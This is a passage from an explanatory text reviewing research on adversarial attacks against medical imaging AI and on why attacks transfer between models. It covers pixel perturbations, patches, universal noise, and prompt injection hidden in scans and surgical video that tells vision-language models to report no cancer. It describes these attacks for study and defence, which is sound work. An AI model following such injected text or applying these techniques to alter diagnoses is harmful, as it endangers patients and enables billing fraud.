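There is strong evidence of a financial motive for attacking medical AI. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some American doctors and hospitals "upcode", choosing the billing codes that pay most. One Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures.

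Attackers could profit from making a network understate disease as well as overstate it. A company testing a cancer drug would profit if a network underestimated the size of tumours on its patients' scans. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a network confirms diabetic eye disease would profit if the network missed mild cases. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also names drug companies and healthcare providers as possible attackers of models that handle medical text.

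However, the Florida dermatologist needed no machine learning. A fraudster could simply submit a photograph of somebody else's cancer, just as an attacker could simply remove a STOP sign. Finlayson and colleagues answer that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for it among previous claims. An adversarial example would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. This is a good answer if insurers run such checks, but swapping the picture is easier if they don't.

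### Access to the file

A sticker on a road sign has to work when filmed by a moving camera in changing light. Someone who edits a medical image after the scanner has recorded it avoids that problem, because the network receives the perturbation exactly as computed. Clinics also standardize positioning and exposure, so even a change made before the image is recorded is subject to less variation than it would be on a road.

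Unlike a dishonest clinic, an outsider would have to break in to tamper with scans, and there are several possible ways to do so. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospitals routinely receive images from outside practices, on unprotected discs or through servers with varying security. A hospital that uses a commercial AI model may then send the images to the company that runs it. Finlayson and colleagues add that American hospitals bought their record systems from hundreds of vendors and had no shared way to verify that a file was unaltered. *Jekyll* (2021), a paper on faking medical images with generative models, also describes healthcare security as poor overall. These accounts make tampering plausible, but they do not measure how often an outsider could alter a stored scan.

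Access may also be the premise that hospitals can do the most about. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash of each image at capture. This short code, computed from the file, would let anyone check later whether the file has changed, a protection that road signs lack. But a hash would not reveal a change made before capture, such as a patch fixed to the lens of a retinal camera.

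### Attacks on retinal, chest and skin classifiers

To test whether such attacks would work, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time. One looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up skin photographs. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs.

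The team attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, and separately with a visible patch that works on any image. For the black-box attacks, they trained a surrogate model of the same design. As a control, they pasted in a patch made from a real image that the classifier had assigned to the desired class with high confidence. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

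| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbed, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The white-box attacks succeeded on every image, with changes the team could not see. The black-box figures probably overstate an attacker's chances, because attacks transfer most easily between networks of the same design. Finlayson and colleagues defend the assumption of a shared design because nearly all successful medical classifiers had come from a handful of pretrained networks. On chest and skin images, the patches transferred better than the perturbations, but anyone looking at the image would notice a patch.

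### Easier to attack, and perhaps easier to catch

Fooling a medical classifier may take an even smaller perturbation than fooling a classifier of everyday photographs. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked networks for the same three kinds of image, varying the maximum perturbation from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, all three iterative attacks cut accuracy below 1%. On chest X-rays, projected gradient descent cut accuracy from 94% to 0.6% at only 0.3/255.

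They give two explanations. Medical images have rich biological textures, so large areas unrelated to the disease can still influence the output. They think it matters more that engineers use very large networks, designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, for tasks with two or three possible answers. The loss then rises steeply around each image, so a tiny change to the image is enough to cause an error. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, cites other researchers who blame the standardised look of medical scans and the similarity between diseased areas and their background.

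The comparison Ma and colleagues draw with everyday photographs is weaker than it looks. Their figure of more than 8/255 for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which must reach one chosen label among many, while their own attacks only had to cause some error. The smallest perturbations are also impossible to save in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which stores whole steps of 1/255 and so cannot hold a change of 0.3/255. Some medical formats store finer steps. In a 16-bit mammogram, the same change would span about 77 levels, so an attacker could save it.

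Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the network's internal values and measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one (guessing gives 50%). One type of detector exceeded 99% against every attack on all three kinds of image, while such detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs. A detector trained on a single attack also detected the others. The likely reason is that a medical image normally activates only a small part of the network's internal map, so the areas an attack activates far from the diseased tissue stand out.

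None of those attacks tried to avoid detection. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) adds a term to the attack's objective that keeps the network's internal values close to those of clean images. This adaptive attack evaded leading detectors with changes still too small to see. A detector may therefore catch an outsider who uses standard software, but a dishonest clinic that knows about the detector can design an attack to evade it.

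### Convolutional networks and transformers in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, which hospitals increasingly scan and store as images. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compares two network designs on such images. A convolutional network applies small filters that respond to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others.

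A convolutional network and a transformer were trained on tissue from 897 patients to recognise three types of kidney cancer, then tested on 249 patients from another hospital. They performed about equally well on unaltered images, with AUCs of 0.960 for the convolutional network and 0.958 for the transformer. Under a projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 0.0015, the convolutional network's AUC fell to 0.429, slightly worse than guessing, and the transformer's fell to 0.827. On a second task, separating two types of stomach cancer, the convolutional network's AUC fell from 0.782 to zero, meaning it ranked every pair of cases the wrong way round.

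Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for large-scale use in pathology because of this "inherent protection", but their results support a weaker claim. Adversarial training raised the convolutional network's AUC under the same attack to 0.932, well above the transformer without adversarial training and slightly above the transformer with it, at 0.906. The transformer's advantage also nearly vanished at a larger budget of 0.1, where projected gradient descent succeeded on 61% of image tiles against the transformer and 64% against the convolutional network. In a blinded test, observers could not reliably see the changes until they reached 0.13 for one design and 0.19 for the other.

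Many pathology laboratories now build on foundation models, large networks, mostly transformers, that developers train on huge collections of slides for others to adapt. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any tissue image without recalculating it. They optimised the pattern on one transformer, and that model's accuracy on nine kinds of bowel tissue fell from about 97% to 12%, close to chance. On two transformers that they had not used in the design, accuracy fell from 97% to 26% and from 96% to 49%. The pattern also worked on convolutional networks.

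The two studies do not contradict each other, because their budgets are so different. The pattern changes colour values by up to 20 steps out of 255. If the budget of 0.0015 in Ghaffari Laleh et al. is on the common scale from 0 to 1, it is about fifty times smaller.

Pathologists judge an entire slide, which contains a great many of the small tiles used in the other tests, so Wang and colleagues also tested the pattern on whole slides. They added it to every tile and put clinical questions to SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about complete slides. Its accuracy on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which guides treatment for breast cancer, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its accuracy over all the questions fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues regard this as proof that the damage carries through to clinical predictions. It does, but the damage is much smaller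 than on single tiles, and an assistant that is right only 54% of the time on clean slides is not ready for clinical use.

### Models that read images and text

Attackers can target general-purpose vision-language models with a simpler method, prompt injection. They hide an instruction in material that the model reads, for instance as small or faint text inside a scan, and need no gradients or surrogate model.

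Clusmann and colleagues tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with obvious, laboratory-confirmed cancers: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. In 594 attacks on four models, they hid text that told the model to report no disease. Without the hidden text, GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumours, and with it 89%. The miss rate rose least for Claude 3 Opus, from 35% to 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 17% to 57%, the lowest rate under attack. Faint text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o but much less well on the Claude models. Instructing the model to behave ethically cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not help the other three, nor did using a second copy of the model as a supervisor.

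*Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, compared hidden text with pixel perturbations. It also used 18 cancer cases across the same six kinds of image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The perturbations were prepared on surrogate models.

| Model | Hidden instructions | Transferred perturbation |
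|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (medical) | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

The model that most often followed hidden instructions was among the hardest to fool with perturbations, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Perturbations made with full knowledge of MedGemma, whose weights are public, succeeded more than 80% of the time. The sample is very small, with only 18 cases, so 6% is a single image.

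Surgical video gives the attacker more time. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added misleading text to 100 clips and gave four models tasks such as finding polyps, spotting bleeding and locating surgical sponges. They consider the connection between the endoscope and the model the most likely point of attack. With the text on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text shown only at the start lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by just nine points. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a false caption denying it reduced Gemini's detection rate from 100% to 77%. When the team disguised the caption as ordinary device information, the rate was 93%. The text that did the most harm to Gemini's performance was therefore also the easiest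 for a surgeon to notice. The disguise made no difference to o4-mini-high, which detected half the bleeds with either version.

Pixel attacks have also become subtler. The attack in *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) changes only the background and leaves the diseased area untouched. After a segmentation program outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, the attack uses four surrogate models to perturb ten patches elsewhere and steer the model's attention towards them. It scored 0.79 against the open model InternVL and about 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are hard to interpret because they come mainly from a language model that judged whether each answer was wrong but clinically plausible, and they do not measure the share of patients misdiagnosed. The perturbation limit of 16/255 was also twice the usual one, and at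 4/255 the score against another open model, QwenVL, fell from 0.74 to 0.43.

These rates describe the systems of 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer models. In the two sets of tests on cancer images, the weakness persisted from one generation of models to the next.

### Who checks the answer

A perturbation leaves a tumour as visible to a radiologist as before. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an expert who reads the image may therefore notice that the network's answer doesn't match it. Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree. This choice would protect a fraudulent claim from an auditor, but it would also limit the attack to cases in which the network might reasonably have given either answer.

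Zhou and colleagues tried a different manipulation, designed to deceive people as well as the network. They used mammograms from 1,284 women to train a diagnostic network and two image generators, one to add cancerous tissue to images of healthy breasts and the other to remove it from images of diseased ones. They then altered the 363 test images that the network had classified correctly, which reversed its classification of 251 (69.1%). Removing a cancer changed the network's classification in 42 of 44 images, and inserting one did so in 209 of 319.

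These alterations change what a correct reading of the image would be, so strictly speaking they are not adversarial examples. Even a perfect network would have made the same mistakes. The results show the danger of tampered records, which also exists in hospitals without AI.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the two most experienced readers found only 29% and 51%. After studying 100 genuine images beside their altered versions, two readers improved and the least experienced got worse. Nobody asked them for a diagnosis, so the study does not show that they would have missed a cancer. In a clinic, radiologists would have the patient's history and earlier scans to compare, but they would not be looking for fakes.

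The protection that human readers offer also depends on how many of them remain. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is a strong case for using AI, and it keeps a radiologist in charge. But fewer people look at the images, so the hospital has fewer chances to notice a wrong answer from the network, whatever its cause.

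Fully automatic decisions were rare when Finlayson and colleagues wrote. American regulators had just approved, in April 2018, the first image-reading algorithm that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. Finlayson and colleagues thought insurers would inevitably require a network's confirmation before paying, and the fraud scenarios depend on that prediction.

Utah now also allows software to prescribe acne medication. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot that Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and reviews the next 400 patients' afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.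 According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the company must report adverse events within 24 hours and tell the state how often the software's choices match the doctors'.

The pilot satisfies three of the four premises. Patients take the photographs themselves, the software decides, and physicians will eventually see only a sample of cases. The fourth premise, motive, is missing because the drugs are mild and a patient who wanted a particular cream could more easily lie on the questionnaire. A motive may emerge if such schemes grow. Utah already lets another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew doctors' prescriptions, despite protests from the state's medical licensing board. Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would like his programme to expand too.

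### Attacks, faults and new scanners

A medical network can also fail without being attacked. If a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its settings or treats a different population, its images may no longer resemble those the network learnt from, a problem called distribution shift. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, give the example of a practitioner lowering the contrast of an ultrasound image by pressing the probe too hard. They also cite a review of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI, fewer than 6% of which had tested the system on outside data. Distribution shift is probably a more urgent problem than attacks for most hospitals, since it needs no attacker and few developers had checked for it.

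The remedies only partly overlap. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues warn that a model can withstand perturbations and still fail after a change of equipment, or the reverse. Their method trains on both attacked images and images with ordinary variations, and they report that it improves robustness to both on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound.

After a wrong diagnosis, it can be difficult to tell whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary change in equipment. A new scanner tends to affect all its images and its errors favour nobody, whereas a fraudster would alter selected images to produce diagnoses that paid more. But the universal noise pattern of Wang and colleagues could affect every image from a machine without pushing the answers in any particular direction, much as a faulty sensor might. Comparing the image file with a hash recorded at capture would identify the cause only if the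 image was changed afterwards.

None of the medical studies here documents the malicious use of an adversarial example in a clinic. The fraud scenarios of Finlayson and colleagues are hypothetical, and Clusmann and colleagues injected their text only in simulation. Such papers also cite real cases of billing fraud and ransomware attacks on hospitals, but these are different crimes from adversarial attacks. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and a hospital that kept no record of the original file could not prove otherwise.

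## Why an attack on one model works on another

Hospitals and carmakers rarely publish their networks, so an outside attacker would usually have to prepare a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target. When Yuan and colleagues listed transferability among the open problems in 2017, researchers could only partly explain it. They now have three explanations that fit together fairly well, and measurements showing that success depends heavily on which two models are involved.

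### Counting successful transfers

Transfer has a direction, from a surrogate s to a target t. The attacker computes the altered pictures using s alone and then shows them to t:

transfer rate (s → t) = Q / P

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines P as the number of altered pictures that fool the surrogate and Q as the number of those that also fool the target. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts a picture only if both models classified it correctly before the attack.

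That extra condition can change the result considerably. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 900 pictures. The target classifies 800 of these correctly when they are unaltered, and the attack makes it misclassify 240 of the 800, a transfer rate of 30%. Including the other 100 pictures, which the target gets wrong with or without the attack, raises the rate to 340 of 900, or 38%.

In a targeted attack, Q includes only the pictures that the target model gives the attacker's chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

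A perturbation is transferable if it works on many models, and universal if the same change works on many inputs. It can have either property without the other, though the noise pattern that Wang, Yang and colleagues designed for tissue images had both.

A query attack probes the target model directly, while a pure transfer attack needs no contact with the target until the final image is ready. Some attackers combine the two by querying the target to train a better surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the surrogate is close enough to the target, any target vulnerable to white-box attacks is also vulnerable to this combined attack.

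### Three levels, and what happened to the third

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three levels of transfer in their survey: to the same architecture trained on different data, to another architecture, and to another task. Szegedy and colleagues found the first kind in 2013, although their adversarial examples were much less effective when the surrogate was trained on different data. Transfer between architectures was less consistent. In 2018 Su and colleagues compared 18 well-known image-recognition networks and concluded that adversarial examples transferred only within families of related architectures. Stronger attacks have since made that conclusion outdated.

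The third level still had no method in 2017, but methods accumulated quickly. By 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* listed transfer between object detectors and segmentation networks, which label every pixel, as an established category. Gu and colleagues and the February 2026 review by Wang and colleagues both cover a range of cross-task attacks.

The most consequential cross-task attacks now involve vision-language models. The attacker alters a picture to fool open image encoders, which are networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content, and the altered picture also changes what a commercial chatbot writes about it. The tasks differ, but many chatbots contain a similar encoder, so the models have more in common than the third level suggests. Methods for cross-task transfer exist, but none works reliably between arbitrary pairs of tasks.

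### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible pictures where a model switches from one answer to another. An adversarial example has crossed the surrogate's boundary, and it transfers if it has also crossed the target's.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between these boundaries for models that read handwritten digits. For one pair of neural networks, the average digit was 1.64 from the first network's boundary in the direction of the attack, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first along the same line. A change of about 1.96 would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and their attacks used changes of length 5. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate tends to transfer badly because it may have landed in the narrow gap between the two boundaries.

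The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. But the gaps in the attack direction were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way their version handled ten classes at once.

An attack can usually push an input across a model's decision boundary in more than one direction, and the more such directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some. If the loss is roughly linear and an attack needs only a fraction α of the largest increase its budget allows, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that work is 1/α², rounded down (it cannot exceed the number of pixel values). An attacker who needs a fifth of the possible increase has 25 such directions. Tramèr and colleagues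 found an average of 44 directions that fooled one simple network, of which 25 also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions they found fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15 and 2.

These networks are small and the task is easy. A change of length 5 spread over a digit's 784 pixels averages about 18% of the brightness range per pixel, which anyone can see. The measurements also don't explain why separately trained models put their boundaries in nearly the same place.

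### Aligned gradients, with a worked example

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the effect of a transferred attack from the slopes of the two models' losses. The attacker moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, ∇ₓJₛ. If the target's loss, Jₜ, is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

ΔJₜ ≈ ε × ‖∇ₓJₜ‖₂ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack follows the target's own gradient, so φ is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is thus the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

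Two linear models are enough to show why an attack on one model can work on another. Suppose the target model computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two measurements of a picture and reports a STOP sign whenever the score is positive. A real STOP sign has x = (0.4, 0.7), which gives a score of 4. The attacker may change x by up to 1 in the ℓ2 norm. For simplicity, the measurements may take any value.

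Suppose the attacker's surrogate computes 4x₁ + 3x₂. A step of length 1 lowers this score most when it goes directly against the weights, which makes it (−0.8, −0.6). The target's weights are (3, 4), so the same step changes its score by 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × (−0.6) = −4.8, from 4 to −0.8, and the target misses the sign. The formula gives the same change, because the target's weights have length 5, the cosine between (4, 3) and (3, 4) is 0.96, and 5 × 0.96 = 4.8.

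Other surrogates do worse:

| Surrogate's weights | Cosine with target | Surrogate's score after attack | Target's score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target itself | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | −3 | 1 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | −4.5 | 4 |

Every attack fools the surrogate it came from, but success on the surrogate does not predict transfer. The attack in the last row pushes its surrogate furthest below zero and has no effect on the target. The attack from the surrogate in the third row would fool the target with a budget of 1.34 instead of 1, whereas a white-box attack needs only slightly more than 0.8. A larger perturbation can make up for poor alignment, but it is easier to see.

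A cosine of 0.6 would be remarkably high for real pictures, though it is unexceptional in two dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so an alignment of just 0.1 does roughly forty times as much damage as random noise of the same length.

The size of the target's gradient also appears in the formula, but a larger gradient does not always make an attack more likely to succeed. Doubling both of the target's weights in the example would double both the effect of the attack and the original score, so the attack would be no more likely to succeed. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same algorithm.

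They tested the theory on digit recognition and Android malware detection, using simple and complex versions of several kinds of classifier. The digit surrogates were trained on 5,900 images that were not in the targets' training data. Attacks transferred more successfully when the gradients of the surrogate and target were better aligned. Simpler, smoother surrogates also produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. A complex model's loss has many bumps that depend on its particular training images. An attack that climbs one of these bumps reaches a point where the surrogate's loss is high but other models' loss is not. An attack on a smooth surrogate usually has to change the image more, but it follows slopes that other models share.

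The neural networks in the digit tests had only two layers of 50 units, so the advantage of simple surrogates may not carry over unchanged to modern networks. An attacker cannot use the cosine to choose a surrogate, because computing it requires the target's gradient.

### Models that rely on the same patterns

Gradients may align because the models have learnt to rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of this idea with an attack that uses no surrogate. They averaged all the handwritten threes and all the sevens, then shifted each digit towards the other class along the difference between the two averages. People could still read the digits, although some showed faint traces of the other numeral. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a simple neural network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

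The change came from the data alone, so the weakness it exploited cannot be a quirk of one model's training. The convolutional network did better, which shows that some models depend on such a pattern less than others. Patterns like this, which help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation, are called non-robust features. Experiments on them are also relevant to why adversarial examples exist.

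This is the most satisfying of the three explanations because it accounts for the other two. Models that rely on the same patterns will have similar slopes, which put their boundaries in similar places. If this explanation is correct, attacks should not transfer between models that solve a task using different patterns, however fragile each model is.

Tramèr and colleagues built such a case by training two models to tell threes from sevens: a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pixel values together. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two central pixels, allowing negative values, so that the pixels had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic model used this signal, but the linear model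 did not because it cannot compute a product.

The usual attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither attack transferred to the other model. An attacker could still fool both at once by combining the two changes. So an attack on one model does not necessarily work on another, even when both are vulnerable. However, the planted signal is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

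### Success rates in a common benchmark

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks for their February 2026 benchmark and sorted them into six classes. Some attacks steady the gradient from one step to the next, some randomly transform the input image at each step, and some replace the loss with one based on the network's internal values. The others modify the surrogate's calculations, attack several surrogates together, or train a second network to produce the perturbations. Most of these techniques are meant to stop the attack from fitting one surrogate too closely.

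The benchmark runs the attacks under the same conditions, on 1,000 photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual figure. The table shows how often four untargeted attacks caused a wrong answer. Unless stated otherwise, the surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
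|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA, a stronger gradient method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

The one-step attack fools the surrogate only half the time, yet it transfers better than the basic iterative attack, which fools the surrogate almost always. Taking more steps fits the attack more closely to the surrogate's peculiarities. Momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, restores some of the lost transfer. Transfer from convolutional networks to transformers remains the hardest in all four rows, but GRA's 70.9% on Swin contrasts sharply with the 2018 finding that attacks do not transfer between model families.

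These rates count every wrong answer, including those a model would have given without an attack. Against one defended model in the benchmark, an adversarially trained network, the weak basic iterative attack scored 39.7% and GRA scored 49.7%. This narrow range suggests that the network would have misclassified many of the images anyway. Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods do no better than established baselines under equal conditions.

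### Which shared traits predict transfer

A benchmark with one main surrogate cannot show which similarities between two models matter for transfer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), Mamede, Neto and Sequeira separated these influences by training 60 networks to tell real faces from AI-manipulated ones. The networks covered every combination of six architectures, five sets of training images and two kinds of pre-training (the general training a network receives before it learns its final task). One kind of pre-training used everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the other used face recognition.

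They then attacked 2,000 manipulated pictures on each network at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested the results on the other 59 networks. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of networks for each of two attacks. One was a version of AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks. The other, CW-EOT, optimises the perturbation over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the picture. The table shows how many percentage points a shared trait added to the transfer rate with the other traits held fixed.

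| Shared trait | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture have similar boundaries close to each picture, whereas networks with the same training history rely on similar cues. That would fit the explanations above, but they did not test it by measuring gradients or internal features.

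Both attacks fooled their own surrogates more than 99% of the time. Averaged over all surrogates, however, AutoAttack transferred to the target for only 7.21% of pictures and CW-EOT for 19.52%. These averages make the targets look safe because they combine well-matched surrogates with poorly matched ones. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted how often at least one of the available perturbations fooled the target. This happened 64.48% of the time, even after they excluded every surrogate with the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images.

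The higher figure, which Mamede and colleagues describe as an upper bound, can mislead too. For each picture, it takes the best result from 60 to 80 altered versions, made with 30 to 40 surrogates and two attacks. If 59 surrogates each fooled a target on a random 7% of pictures, about 99% of pictures would have at least one version that fooled it. Someone who can keep submitting new versions until one works may approach the higher figure, but someone with a single attempt, such as a clinic filing one insurance claim per patient, would do much worse unless they could guess a well-matched surrogate.

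The detectors were also far from perfect on unaltered pictures. Their average AUC on a mixture of manipulations was 75.3%, and it fell to 62.6% when the real images came from another source. Each combination of traits had only one training run, so some differences between individual pairs may be due to chance.

### Pre-training in medical imaging

Shared pre-training is especially relevant to medicine, where labelled images are scarce and developers often start from a network trained on ImageNet. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) compared pre-trained networks with networks that started from random weights on three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and spread of breast cancer in lymph-node tissue.

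Pre-training could make attacks transfer much better, even between different architectures. The more it improved a network's ordinary performance, the more it increased transfer, so it exposes developers most on the tasks where they have most reason to use it. Transfer probably increases because the network used to design the attack and the network being attacked both keep some of what they learnt from everyday photographs, including weaknesses.

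Transferred attacks were considerably less successful when the surrogate and target were developed on different medical images, and the drop was larger when their architectures also differed. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier black-box studies of medical networks, including that of Finlayson's group, trained the surrogate and target on the same data. Those earlier results therefore apply to an unusually well-informed attacker, and a hospital that trains on private images should be somewhat harder to attack.

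Another experiment suggests that the pre-trained part of a network contributes a lot to transfer. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that universal perturbations computed from everyday pictures alone could fool networks that classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Mamede and colleagues found a similar effect of pre-training with newer networks and a different task, making it one of the better-supported findings about transfer.

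### Choosing the wrong answer, and commercial models

In early work, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks transfer much more readily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack can move the input anywhere outside the region of the correct answer, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region of one particular label, on a model whose regions the attacker cannot see. The February 2026 benchmark gives targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones 10.

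This difficulty offers little protection to the many medical systems that have only two classes. As Yuan and colleagues note, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent in that case. A dermatologist who wants a benign mole classified as malignant only has to make the network misclassify it.

Chatbots that describe pictures have no fixed list of labels, which should make targeted transfer harder still. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, explain that the perturbation must convey the meaning of a chosen target picture to systems whose encoders and image preparation are unknown. Their attack, like others of its kind, alters the original picture so that several open encoders represent it much like the target. Using several encoders favours changes that affect them all,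 which attackers hope will also affect the closed model.

An attack developed on one model often works on another. In May 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reported success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no more resistant to this attack. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of images and found that its attack also worked on models that reason at length before answering. Developers have since released newer models, and none of these tests involved driving or medical decisions. The results do show that keeping a model's weights secret has not been enough to stop targeted attacks from transferring to it.

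Closed models are still harder to attack than open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to a larger gap between the surrogate and target models, and uses several surrogates and randomly varied inputs to overcome it.

Part of that gap may lie outside the network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked a face-recognition network with full knowledge of its weights, but varied the software that finds and crops the face beforehand. One attack on the same network succeeded every time when the cropping software matched and only 22% of the time when it did not. The method of shrinking the image made little difference. A production car also processes the camera image in ways an outsider cannot see, which may be one reason stickers prepared on public sign detectors failed in 28 of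 30 combinations.

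## Proposed ways to stop attacks from transferring

If outsiders can attack a hidden network only through a surrogate, then a defence that stops transfer also stops outsiders. The 2017 survey drew roughly this conclusion, and many later defences rely on it. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The attacker does not have the target's weights.
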